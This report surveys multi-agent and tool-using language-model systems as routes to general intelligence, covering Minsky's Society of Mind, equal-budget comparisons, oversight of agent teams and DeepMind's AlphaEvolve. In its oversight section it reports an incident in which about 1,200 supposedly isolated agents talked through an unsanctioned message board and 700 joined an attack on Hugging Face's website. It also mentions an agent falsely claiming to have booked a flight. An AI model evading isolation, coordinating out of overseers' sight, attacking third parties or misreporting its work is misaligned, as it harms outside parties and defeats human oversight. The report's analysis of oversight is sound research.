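# Society-of-mind architectures and tool-using language model ensembles as routes to general machine intelligence

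## What the claim is, and the parts such systems are built from

A machine system has general intelligence if it is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Over the past decade, developers have pursued this goal mainly by training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power. Another idea is that general intelligence may come from arranging many parts, so that no single model needs to have all of it. Marvin Minsky, an American computer scientist and pioneer of artificial intelligence (AI), gave this idea its best-known form in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. The idea has come back since 2022, as engineers have connected language models to tools and to one another. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that the path to more powerful AI runs through "composing richer social systems" rather than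 "building a single colossal oracle".

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists groups of agents as one of four routes by which AI might move beyond the human level, alongside continued scaling, new algorithms and AI that improves AI. The researchers think progress could come along several routes at once. They say nobody yet knows whether adding agents to a group uses computation more or less efficiently than enlarging a model.

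### Two versions of the claim

The strong version of the claim, due to Minsky, is that unintelligent parts become intelligent together when they are organised in the right way. His elementary process, the mental agent, does only "some simple thing that needs no mind or thought at all" (quoted in Ananthaswamy, 2026, *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*). Minsky insisted on mindless parts because he wanted to explain what a mind is, and an explanation that relies on smaller minds leaves that unexplained.

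The weak version of the claim, which is the modern one, holds that parts which are already general can do more when organised. A language model today can write software or summarise a contract on its own, so nobody building a team of such models starts from mindless parts. *Examining the Society of Mind*, an essay on Minsky's book, argues that his societies should not be pictured as human communities, because individual humans are general-purpose while his mental agents are quite specialised. By that standard, a team of language models looks more like an office than like Minsky's society of mind. Ananthaswamy also declines to equate Minsky's theory with what today's agents do.

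The difference affects what counts as evidence. If no mental agent can do anything that requires thought, whatever the society achieves is due to its organisation. In a team of language models, the best member could perhaps have done most of the work alone, so it is unclear how much the organisation added. A success by such a team therefore supports the weak version but is little evidence for the strong one.

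One mathematical argument for many parts sits somewhere between the two, because its parts are specialists. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suppose that the world's tasks fall into K types, with type k making up a share α_k of the total. A single model has one set of parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, and training looks for the θ that makes the weighted sum of errors, Σ α_k L_k(θ), as small as possible. If different types call for different parameters, the compromise does worse than a set of specialists by roughly

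Σ (α_k / 2) ‖θ − θ_k*‖²

where θ_k* is the best setting for task type k, and the distance counts for more where the error rises steeply. A router that sends each task to the matching specialist avoids this penalty.

The argument assumes a router that almost never errs, but recognising the type of problem can be a large part of solving it. It also assumes that the specialists' parameters conflict. A big enough network might hold many skills with little conflict between them, which would reduce the penalty. The advantage does not apply to a team of copies of one model, because the copies have the same parameters.

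### The building blocks

A **language model** is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then train further to follow instructions and to reason. It reads and writes **tokens**, which can be words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives the average length of a token for Claude models as about 3.5 English characters. The **context window** is the text that a model can refer to while it writes, a kind of working memory. In the largest Claude models it holds up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Everything a model uses in an answer comes from either its parameters or this window. When the window is nearly full, the surrounding software can replace the conversation with a summary, but details may be lost. This limit is one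 practical reason to divide work among several agents, each with its own window.

On its own, a language model answers one prompt and stops, and it keeps no memory between calls. The **harness** is the ordinary software around it that supplies tools, memory and permissions, and that calls the model repeatedly. A model running in such a loop is an **agent**, which can act, receive the result and act again. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the harness from the "scaffold" of instructions and tool descriptions, but notes that many products call all of it the harness, as this report does. The same model can behave very differently in two harnesses, so testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. The "best single part" of a team should therefore be a model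 with a good harness and the same tools, because a bare model would be too weak a comparison.

A **tool call** is a request that the model writes and the harness carries out in another program, such as a search engine or a database. The result comes back to the model as text.

An **ensemble** combines the outputs of several models, or several runs of one model, into one answer, most simply by majority vote. Voting removes mistakes that members make independently, but not **correlated errors**, which several members make together.

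In a **team**, two or more agents exchange messages or share the work on one task. Often one of them is an **orchestrator**, which divides the task and assigns the parts. In an example from *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an orchestrator producing a financial report has one agent search for news and company filings, a second extract the figures and a third run code to analyse trends, and then writes the summary itself. Agents can also coordinate without addressing each other, through a **shared workspace** such as a database or code repository, where one agent writes and another later reads.

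### One request, step by step

Suppose the manager of an online shop asks how many orders the warehouse dispatched in March.

1. The harness sends the model the question, together with descriptions of the available tools. One of the tools runs queries on the orders database.
2. The model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and some arguments, here a range of dates. It then stops. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, the model "never runs anything on its own".
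3. The harness runs the query. The database returns the number 212.
4. The harness calls the model a second time, with the whole conversation so far and the new result. The model writes a draft answer, 212. Because this reply contains no tool call, the loop ends.
5. A second agent now receives the question, the query and the draft, with instructions to check them. It writes its own query, which returns 231, and reports that the earlier query had selected orders by date of purchase instead of date of dispatch.
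6. The harness puts this report into the first agent's context window, and the first agent writes a corrected answer.

The second agent was useful here. The first agent reached its draft in two model calls, and the full exchange took five. With three more calls and an instruction to check its own work, the first agent might have caught the mistake alone. The second agent did have the advantage of starting without the reasoning that produced the mistake. But if both agents run on the same model, they could also have misread the question in the same way, and the manager would have received the wrong number with the second agent's approval.

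### What counts as general machine intelligence

Researchers mostly call general machine intelligence "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, and some define it more demandingly than others. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that reaches at least the human median on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. Tomašev and colleagues require more, namely the ability to perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Liao and colleagues start from two older definitions. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined machine intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In 2019, François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and how much experience it gets. A system that performs well only because engineers have already built a tool for every task in the test would fare worse on Chollet's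 measure than on Legg and Hutter's.

Generality may come in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, Morris and colleagues compared nine definitions of AGI in 2023 and proposed sorting systems into narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to the two-way split and suggested five levels of generality, from mastery of a single task to the full range of human cognitive work.

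Most definitions of AGI assume a single system. The DeepMind researcher Kalesha Bullard, in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, argues that this leaves out abilities that exist only in collectives, such as ants' ability to form a bridge with their bodies for other ants to cross. Bullard borrows a model from game theory in which each player has a set of skills, and a coalition can perform a task only if its members together have every skill the task requires. A coalition can therefore perform all the tasks even if no member could perform more than a few alone. Tomašev and colleagues go further and describe AGI as a possible "state of affairs" across an economy of agents.

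The wording "at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks" allows for a collective, provided that somebody can say where the system begins and ends. The model of coalitions leaves out an important condition, which is that the skills in a group are useful only if its members can find one another, pass on what they have learned and combine their work.

### Equal budgets

Two questions apply to any such arrangement, existing or proposed. How much does it add beyond its best single part when both use the same amount of computation, and what can an overseer see of its operation?

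The condition about computation is needed because teams usually use more of it. K agents working for T rounds make about K × T model calls, while a single agent makes one (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi 2026, *PACE*). Extra computation can raise accuracy without any communication between agents, for example by taking a vote among several answers from one model or by letting the model reason for longer. So when a team beats one quick answer, the extra computation may account for its whole lead.

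Counting calls even understates the difference, because agents also read each other's messages. If every agent reads each peer's latest message from the second round onward, one run uses as many tokens as

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent answers, where r is the fraction of an answer's tokens that the model writes, the rest being the prompt it reads. Take five agents that debate for two rounds, with prompts as long as their answers, so that r is one half. The run costs as much as 20 independent answers. A fair rival would be a vote among 20 answers, or one agent that spends the same tokens on a single long chain of reasoning.

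Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits a team's lead over one quick answer into two parts. The effect of coordination is the gap between the team and the best system without communication on the same budget. The effect of computation is the gap between that best system and the quick answer. If even one system without communication does as well as the team while using no more resources, coordination brought no gain. A team that beats one with at least as many resources hasn't proved a gain, because nobody can test every such system and a better one may exist.

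There is also a theoretical reason to expect that teams pay a price. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, call the correct answer Y, the full context C, and the messages that agents write from that context M. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Messages cannot tell a reader more about the answer than the full context does. A perfect reader of the context could always match the team, if only by writing the same messages and then reading them.

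Real models overlook relevant facts in long or cluttered text, and Tran and Kiela accept that a well-designed team may then recover what a single pass would miss. The comparison also changes when no agent has the full context. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's example, three agents each hold one random bit, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. One agent alone, or two together, can do no better than guess, but all three can always get the answer right by pooling their bits. The team is unnecessary if all three bits can be put into one context window.

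Comparing systems on an equal budget also requires choosing a unit. Tran and Kiela fix the number of thinking tokens, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning, and divide them among a team's members. One could instead fix total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of samples or the number of tool calls. Agents that work in parallel may finish sooner but cost more, so the choice of unit can change whether a team comes out ahead.

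An equal-budget comparison still works for someone with an important problem, who might reasonably be glad to pay twenty times as much for a better answer. The single agent also gets twenty times the budget, and the team passes if it keeps improving beyond the budget at which the single agent stops.

### What an overseer can see

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it and stop or correct it. For a single agent, the main record is the transcript, which contains its outputs, tool calls and intermediate results in order. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent finishes. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, so an overseer has to check both. People can also intervene through the harness, which can hold back a tool call before it runs.

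Dividing the work among several agents could make this easier, because their messages are text that a person can read, whereas much of what happens inside one model leaves no readable trace. But very large groups of agents could work far faster than humans and produce more than anyone could read in full. Genewein and colleagues list how people could steer such groups as an unsolved research problem.

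Agents may also communicate in ways nobody planned. Ananthaswamy quotes a report by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were meant to stay isolated had found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, which in effect gave them a shared workspace. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later joined the attack.

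Evans and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from human institutions. They propose organizing agents as courts and governments are organized, with defined roles and bodies that check one another. People would be among the members, and some AI systems would audit others. These audits are less useful when the auditor and the agent it checks make correlated errors, as they may well do if both run on the same model.

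## Minsky's theory: a mind made of simple processes

### From a robot to a book

Minsky's theory grew out of an attempt to make a robot play with children's blocks. In the late 1960s he and Seymour Papert, his collaborator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), connected a television camera and a mechanical hand to a computer so that the robot could look at a structure of blocks and build a copy. The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972* recalls that the group was at first proud when the computer could see a single well-lit cube clearly enough to add it to a tower. By the time of that proposal, the machine had looked at several blocks that partly hid one another, taken the structure apart and rebuilt it in mirror image.

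No method worked well alone, as Minsky recounted in *The Society of Mind* (1986). The camera rarely gave enough information to make out an object's shape, so the robot also needed knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. When vision failed, the group added programs that checked a block's position by touch. Other programs kept the hand clear of obstacles, planned the work and verified that each planned step had happened. Even the common-sense rule against reusing a block already in the tower turned out to be complicated. After writing hundreds of small programs, Minsky and Papert concluded that only a society of different processes could do the job.

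This went against the usual view of the time. In 1962 Allen Newell, another founder of the field, had written that a problem solver should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net". *Examining the Society of Mind*, by Push Singh, a doctoral student who worked with Minsky, tells the history. Minsky and Papert developed their alternative in the early 1970s and had a substantial draft of a book by 1976, but they abandoned it because the ideas were not mature enough. Papert turned to theories of education. Minsky continued alone and published parts of the theory separately, including a paper on memory, *K‐Lines* (1980). The book appeared in 1986 as *The Society of Mind*, with 270 short essays in thirty chapters. Its sequel, *The Emotion Machine*, was published in 2006.

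### Builder

Minsky's main example is a child who builds a tower. He supposes that the child's mind contains a mental agent, Builder, which does no physical work and only turns on three others, Begin, Add and End. Adding a block is too big a job for one mental agent, so Add relies on Find, Get and Put. The work goes like this:

1. Builder turns on Begin, which chooses a place for the tower.
2. Builder turns on Add, and Add turns on Find, which uses See to locate a free block.
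3. Add turns on Get. Move brings the hand to the block, and Grasp closes the fingers.
4. Add turns on Put. Move brings the hand to the top of the tower, and Release opens the fingers.
5. End decides whether the tower is high enough. If it isn't, Add runs again.

Minsky gives two answers to whether Builder knows how to build towers. As an agency, meaning everything that Builder and its subordinates accomplish as a unit, it seems to know its job, because towers get built. As a mental agent, it is a switch that turns other switches on and off, and it knows nothing about blocks or hands. Drivers see a steering wheel in the same two ways. They normally think of it as what changes the car's direction, but when the steering fails they see it as one part among many, which turns a shaft that turns a gear.

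Builder's skill comes from how its agents are connected. Nobody could predict what Builder does from the names of its agents, such as Begin, Add and Find, without also knowing which agents turn on which others. Minsky compares this to a box that holds a mouse. No single board can contain the mouse, but six boards arranged as a box block its way in every direction.

Minsky acknowledges in *The World of Blocks*, the part of the book that introduces Builder, that his diagram of it leaves out a great deal. The agent See has to recognise blocks in any light, even when they are partly hidden, and Move must not hit the tower or the child's face. Minsky's rule is that whenever a mental agent has to do something complicated, the theorist must replace it with a group of simpler ones. Otherwise the theory would resemble a famous nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside.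 Builder satisfies the rule easily, but See is little more than a name for a problem that the MIT group had worked on for years.

The strict chain of command also soon breaks down. To judge whether a scene contains two blocks or three, See may need Move to push the front block aside, while Move needs See to look for obstacles. Each then works for the other, and both need temporary memory to keep track of the jobs they have interrupted.

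### Memory: K-lines and frames

A child who has built one tower should find the next one easier. Minsky explains this with K-lines, or knowledge-lines. A K-line works like a wire that connects to all the mental agents active when a person solves a problem or has a good idea. Turning on the K-line later activates the same agents and puts the person in a similar state of mind. The book's section *K-Lines* illustrates this with an image from Kenneth Haase, a student at MIT. Before repairing a bicycle, a person smears their hands with red paint, so that every tool they use gets a red mark. The next time, they take out all the red tools before they start. Other jobs get other colours, and one tool can carry several.

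Minsky makes the idea precise by assuming that a mental agent is always either active or quiet. A total state of mind specifies which mental agents are active and which quiet. A partial state specifies only that certain ones are active and leaves the rest open. A toy mind with ten mental agents has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, total states. A K-line that arouses three of them produces a partial state compatible with 2⁷, or 128, of these. A mind can therefore be in many partial states at once. A small white ball is easy to imagine because size, colour and shape involve different mental agents, whereas a round square is hard to imagine because "round" and "square" compete for the same ones.

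A K-line that brought back everything would be useless because it would also restore the old goal, and the person would forget why they wanted the memory. Minsky therefore supposes that K-lines attach firmly at a middle level of detail and weakly above and below it. Someone who once built toy towers and now wants to build a house can still use Find, Get and Put. Begin and End are too specific to towers, and Grasp is too specific to small blocks.

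The weak attachments supply default assumptions. A person who hears that Jack is flying a kite may picture it as red, but will drop that assumption on learning that the kite is green.

Minsky himself points out an obvious flaw in the scheme, which is that even a wrench that didn't fit the bicycle gets red paint. A working version would need a policy for deciding what to attach. It would also need ways to find the right K-line later and adapt the old solution to the new problem, which Singh lists among the open questions.

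Frames, which Minsky had proposed in the mid-1970s, are larger units of knowledge. *The Society of Mind* (Muco, 2015), a set of slides for an MIT course, likens a frame to an application form with blanks. A frame for an event might have blanks for who acted, what changed, where and with what tool. Each blank normally starts with a default assumption, which is replaced when better information is available. These defaults let a person understand a situation from very little evidence.

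Several frames can also share blanks. In Minsky's example, each view of a cube has its own frame, and the frames are linked through the sides that the views have in common. Someone walking around the cube therefore does not have to analyze it from scratch at every step.

### Conflict and growth

Mental agents that need the same hand or eye will conflict. Minsky imagines that the child's mind also contains Wrecker, which enjoys knocking towers down. Builder and Wrecker both work for Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls. Both of these work for Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. The **principle of noncompromise** explains how the mind avoids deadlock without a supreme controller. The longer a conflict lasts among a mental agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals. If Builder and Wrecker cannot settle whether the tower is finished, Play-with-Blocks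 weakens, then Play, and eventually Sleep may take control.

Unlike a vote in an ensemble, this does not combine the competing proposals. In Singh's more ambitious reading of the principle, a manager treats a disagreement as a sign that it should bring in another point of view, from which the conflict disappears, and that would be a way of finding better answers. In the story of the tired child, though, Sleep has nothing to do with towers and wins only because the child is tired. The principle explains much more about how a mind gets past a conflict than about how it finds correct answers. Minsky allowed that large agencies might learn to bargain, for instance by promising Wrecker a louder crash if it waits for one more block, but single agents are too simple for that.

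According to **Papert's principle**, some of the most important steps in mental growth come from "new administrative ways to use what one already knows" and not simply from new skills. Minsky pictures the mind growing in layers, each learning to use the skills of the layer before. Once a layer has acquired a substantial skill, it tends to stop changing, and another begins to form on top of it.

According to the principle, a child with the same skills but a better manager to organise them should be able to do more. This is one of the easier parts of the theory to test in a computer program, because researchers can replace the program's manager and leave the rest alone, which they cannot do in a child's mind.

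### How a mind supervises itself

Minsky thought that much of what people know is what not to do, and he assigned this knowledge to two kinds of mental agent. A **suppressor** waits until a person has a bad idea and then blocks the action. A **censor** intervenes earlier, in the states of mind that usually lead to the idea, so that the idea never occurs. If someone who has burned a hand reaches for a hot pan, a suppressor might stop them. Later, a censor may keep them from even thinking of touching the pan with bare hands.

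A censor works invisibly, blocking a bad idea before it forms and so saving the time it would take to have the idea and reject it. In the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, Minsky suspects that such agents make up most of human memory. He supposes psychologists have neglected them because it is hard to study what people do not think. For the same reason, a censor that wrongly blocked a good idea would be very hard to discover.

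Censors and suppressors deal with particular mistakes. Minsky proposes the **B-brain** to deal with general failures of thinking, such as going round in circles. He divides the brain into an A-brain, which senses and acts on the outside world, and a B-brain, which is connected only to the A-brain. The B-brain makes the A-brain do something else if it keeps repeating itself, and take a broader view if it is lost in detail. It can also make the A-brain remember something that went well.

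The B-brain does not need to understand the problem. Minsky compares it to a management consultant, who can assess how a client works without knowing all the details of the client's profession. This makes one B-brain useful for many kinds of thinking, but it also leads to mistakes. In *B-Brains*, the section that introduces the idea, the B-brain interferes when the A-brain is adding up a long column of numbers, because the work looks like a repetitive loop. Failing to interfere seems at least as serious an error. An A-brain that moved steadily towards a wrong answer would show no loops or confusion, so the B-brain would have no reason to stop it.

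Adding more supervisors would not necessarily help. Minsky allows for a C-brain that watches the B-brain, and so on, but he warns that the whole system might become unstable if an A-brain and a B-brain watched each other too closely.

Minsky also argued that no part of a mind can observe everything the other parts are doing. In his view, a supervisor has access to only a fraction of the activity beneath it, messages take time to arrive, and different agencies use different internal languages. People are therefore least aware of what their minds do best. If he was right, a mind's account of its own workings is a poor basis for overseeing it. Minsky thought that even sensing every internal detail might make a mind harder to understand, because the observer would still lack a theory of what the details meant.

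### What researchers built

According to Singh, few people had tried to implement much of the theory by 2003, but several had used parts of it. The book directly inspired Pattie Maes to build a planning system out of a network of simple elements. Robert Hearn controlled a simulated robot with several of Minsky's mechanisms, and later used K-lines as the basic element of a programming language. K-lines also led to a technique called derivational analogy, in which a program saves the whole search that produced an old solution, including the dead ends, and reuses it on a similar problem.

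In *Computing commonsense*, Singh, Minsky and Eslick (2004) of MIT's Media Lab describe an ambitious design with perhaps millions of mental agents, each about the size of a rule or a small subroutine. Only some agents are active at any time, and each active set is a different "way to think", such as reasoning by analogy or simulating what will happen next. The idea developed from Minsky's K-lines.

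Two kinds of mental agent control switching between ways of thinking. **Critics** recognise that the current one is failing, and **selectors** turn on another. Several critics may be active at once and favour different selectors. In the simplest version, the selector with the most support from the active critics wins. A more sophisticated version would learn from experience which critics and selectors are useful in which situations.

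The design has six layers: innate reactions, learned reactions, deliberation, reflection, self-reflection and self-conscious thinking. Upper layers detect faults in the layers beneath them, which extends the B-brain idea to several levels of supervision. Critics in the reactive layers deal with the outside world, for example by moving the system away from a loud noise. A reflective critic might detect that a search has grown too large and call for a method that yields fewer alternatives. One self-reflective critic responds to a lack of knowledge by recommending quitting and going to graduate school.

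Changing methods usually means starting over. To avoid this, the design links corresponding parts of different representations, an arrangement called a **panalogy**, for "parallel analogy". In *Common Sense*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) gives the example of Charles handing Joan a book. A person can think of this as a movement through space, a gesture with a social motive or a transfer of permission to use the book. If the three interpretations share places for giver, gift and receiver, the person can switch between them immediately.

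In the 2004 design, a robot can use the same kind of link when it plans a route past a talkative robot named Robbie. The link passes information from the route planner to a set of social rules, which predict a delay. Updating at once lets the robot reject the route before it finishes planning. Delaying the update saves work on representations the robot may never need, but the robot may explore bad routes first.

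The planned test returned to blocks, with two simulated robots, Blue and Pink, building towers together in a world with realistic physics. In the paper's example, Blue wants a tower three blocks high but cannot reach the third block. A critic detects that the method has failed, and a selector switches Blue from thinking about its body to thinking about social relations. Blue works out that Pink is near the block and that helping would take Pink little effort, so Blue says that it cannot reach the block and points. Singh and colleagues break this episode into 31 steps, each with its own layer and subject.

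In October 2004 this was still mostly a plan. The implementation was under way, but many of the critics and ways to think existed only as informal English sentences. The 31 steps illustrate the design and were not recorded from a running program. Singh and colleagues write that each step would presumably involve many more mental agents than they list. They also hoped that other laboratories would run the same simulated world, switch mental agents on and off, and measure the effect on many tasks. Such an experiment would have shown what each part added, but the paper contains no such results.

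### Objections and replies

Seventeen years after the book appeared, the theory still had no complete working version. Singh found this curious, because Soar, a rival design meant to explain the mind with a small set of basic mechanisms, had gone through a series of working versions. He partly blamed the book, which scatters its mechanisms across many essays and leaves many details for others to fill in. He also thought the theory was ahead of its time, since few researchers in the 1980s and 1990s could comfortably think about learning, language, perception and action together.

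Minsky had replied to this kind of complaint in 1977, before the book existed. He expected some colleagues to "cry out for more lower-level details", and answered that details would miss the point if machines built from them could not think. He thought the field lacked good ideas about the overall organisation of a mind. This is a reasonable defence of an early sketch, but a weaker one of the theory's central claim. Minsky and Papert discovered how hard block-building was only when they tried to make a robot do it, and building a full society of mind would probably reveal similar difficulties.

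Blackboard systems, a related kind of program, ran into trouble as they grew. In these systems, programs with different methods coordinate through an early form of shared workspace. According to Singh, nobody had built one with hundreds of participants. Most of the programs could not interpret one another's entries, and those that could often conflicted. Singh suspected that the remedy was more knowledge about which methods to use when, much as Papert's principle suggests. That may be right, but then the managers need a great deal of knowledge, and the source of that knowledge has to be explained.

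The theory is open to an objection about learning because it gives no procedure that would turn experience into millions of useful mental agents. It does describe several ways to learn, such as collecting separate examples, finding one description that covers them all, drawing analogies and finding new ways to describe old knowledge. According to the theory, children also acquire goals through praise and blame from people they are attached to. The 2004 paper names new critics, new selectors and K-lines as the main means of learning and explicitly goes no further. Minsky would have rejected a demand for one general method, since he regarded "learning" as a catch-all word for many different processes.

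Singh and colleagues likewise doubted that "some simple algorithm or principle" could account for anything comparable to the human mind. They pointed out that even an ordinary computer needs thousands of small programs and files. Language models are strong evidence against part of this view, because next-word prediction and some further training have given them a very wide range of knowledge and skills, including much common sense that Minsky's group had expected to assemble piece by piece. The theory might still be right about the trained network, because a simple training method could produce many specialised mechanisms inside it.

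The theory is also hard to test. If Builder cannot explain something a child does, a theorist can always add another agent, and when a censor works, there is normally nothing to observe. Minsky accepted some untidiness. He wrote that physics might manage with about a dozen basic principles, but psychology would have to combine hundreds of smaller theories. He told his readers to treat the first rough ideas as scaffolding and to discard those that no longer fit. The theory still gives no way to choose between two societies of mind that both produce a tower. The separate mechanisms are easier to test, because a researcher can run a program with and without its K-lines, or its critics, and compare the results.

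### When the parts are already general

Minsky's mental agents cannot converse because each does very few things. The fewer things a mental agent does, the less likely any of them corresponds to something another one does, so there is almost nothing to translate. Mental agents therefore influence one another indirectly, by turning on K-lines or sending signals along a shared bundle of wires. In a scheme Minsky took from the computer scientist Calvin Mooers, each signal uses a random selection of the wires, and the receiving mental agents gradually learn what the patterns mean. With 100 wires and ten to a signal, there are about 17 trillion possible signals, and two random ones share only one wire on average.

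The agents in today's teams, including those whose designers cite Minsky, can write to each other in English to explain what they want and negotiate, and they can often do each other's jobs. People can read the messages too, which would be much harder with the signals on Minsky's wires. Most of his machinery for making mindless parts cooperate is therefore unnecessary, but agents this capable break his rule that no part may itself be intelligent. If a language model took Builder's place, with the camera and the hand as its tools, it would be, in Minsky's terms, the person hidden inside the chess-playing machine, because it could plan the tower, work out why it was swaying and ask for help with a block it could not reach.

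## AlphaEvolve: language models joined to an automatic evaluator

A language model with tools lies somewhere between Minsky's society of mindless parts and a team of general-purpose models. The model can plan and write, while each tool, such as a calculator or a database, does one simple thing, usually more reliably than the model could.

### From calculators to evaluators

In 2022 Ehud Karpas and colleagues at AI21 Labs described MRKL, a design in which a router sends each question to an expert module, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database. A general language model answers when no module fits. The same year, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia, so that each result can change the next step. Most agents now run in this kind of loop.

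Toolformer, which Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta presented in 2023, learned when to call a tool. The researchers had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then trained the model on the text with those calls included. The prediction error served as an automatic score, so nobody had to label the useful calls by hand.

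In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system built around such a score. Language models propose changes to a program, and ordinary software runs and scores every new version. A fixed procedure sends everything the models write to the evaluator, whereas in ReAct and Toolformer the model decides when to use a tool.

### The loop

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user defines success and the system searches for a way to achieve it. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator, a function h that takes a candidate solution and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. If the user wants the largest possible graph with a certain property, h runs the candidate program to produce a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns its size. The starting program has to run, but it can be as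 crude as a function that always returns the same number.

The system then repeats these steps:

1. The controller, an ordinary program, draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, some instructions and any background from the user, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model writes changes to the parent, usually by quoting a passage of code and giving its replacement.
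4. The controller applies the changes, which produces a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and returns its scores.
6. The database stores the child with its scores. Programs that did well can return as parents or inspiration in later rounds.

Two Google models wrote the changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many candidates quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. Novikov and colleagues call the pair an ensemble, but the models never vote. The evaluator scores each proposal separately, so a correct answer that only one model finds can win even among many bad proposals, whereas it would normally lose a vote. Mistakes that both models make also do less harm if the evaluator catches them.

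The database is a shared workspace. The prompt includes useful earlier attempts, so a model doesn't need to retain them itself. The database also preserves variety, because the search could get stuck on one idea if the controller always returned the highest-scoring program. Its design draws on MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate in each of many categories, and on "island" models, in which several populations evolve mostly apart.

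Evaluating a single candidate program can take around 100 hours of computing time, which the system spreads over many machines. To avoid wasting this time on bad programs, users can set up increasingly difficult tests, and a program that fails an early one skips the rest. Users can also have each program scored in several ways. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when only one score mattered. They suggest that programs that are good in different ways give the models more varied examples to learn from.

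### What each part contributes

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time, the kind of experiment that Singh and colleagues had hoped for in 2004. They used two tasks, finding faster ways to multiply matrices and arranging spheres around a central sphere. They repeated each setting three times and plotted the scores against the computing budget.

The most informative comparison removed evolution. The models received the same starting program every time, so no attempt could build on another. This is close to an equal-budget comparison between an organised system and repeated sampling, and the organised system did better on both tasks. Leaving background information out of the prompts also made the results worse on both. On the matrix task alone, the researchers tried three further changes:

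- They used only a small model.
- They let the system evolve just one function instead of the whole file.
- They stopped the models from suggesting improvements to their own instructions.

Each of these lowered the scores as well.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that the loop improves on many independent attempts. But they cover only two tasks, and they don't compare the loop with the alternative that would now be most natural, a single agent that can run the evaluator itself and decide what to try next. Such an agent could also build on its earlier attempts, as far as its context window allows.

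The quality of the models clearly matters too. FunSearch, DeepMind's similar system from 2023, used small models and gained nothing from larger ones. It needed millions of samples to evolve 10 or 20 lines of code, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can evolve hundreds of lines. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubts much of what DeepMind wrote about the system but calls the reduction in samples remarkable and unexpected. Google's models are not essential, however. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system with a similar loop that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

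### Saving one multiplication

The standard method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the product is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though with more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method to the blocks and then again within each block product takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

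AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. Mathematicians already knew some methods that use fewer than 49, but those do not work when the entries are themselves blocks of numbers, so they do not extend to larger matrices. In the 56 years after Strassen's method, nobody had found one with fewer than 49 that works on blocks, except in arithmetic modulo 2.

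Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more for large matrices, because the method can be applied recursively. A 16×16 matrix is a 4×4 arrangement of 4×4 blocks, so each count in the second column below is the square of the count in the first. For a 1,024×1,024 matrix, the first-column count is raised to the fifth power.

| Method | 4×4 | 16×16 | 1,024×1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School | 64 | 4,096 | 1,074 million |
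| Strassen | 49 | 2,401 | 282 million |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 2,304 | 255 million |

At the largest size, AlphaEvolve's method uses about 10 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. For n×n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as about n^2.807 with Strassen's method (the exact exponent is log₄ 49) and about n^2.792 with AlphaEvolve's (log₄ 48).

All methods of this type have the same form, which Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* writes as

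AB = Σ L_s(A) · R_s(B) · P_s, for s = 1, …, r

Here L_s(A) is a weighted sum of the entries of A, R_s(B) is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and P_s is a fixed matrix that determines where their product goes in the answer. Each term requires one multiplication. The task is to find weights that make the equation true for all A and B with the fewest terms, r.

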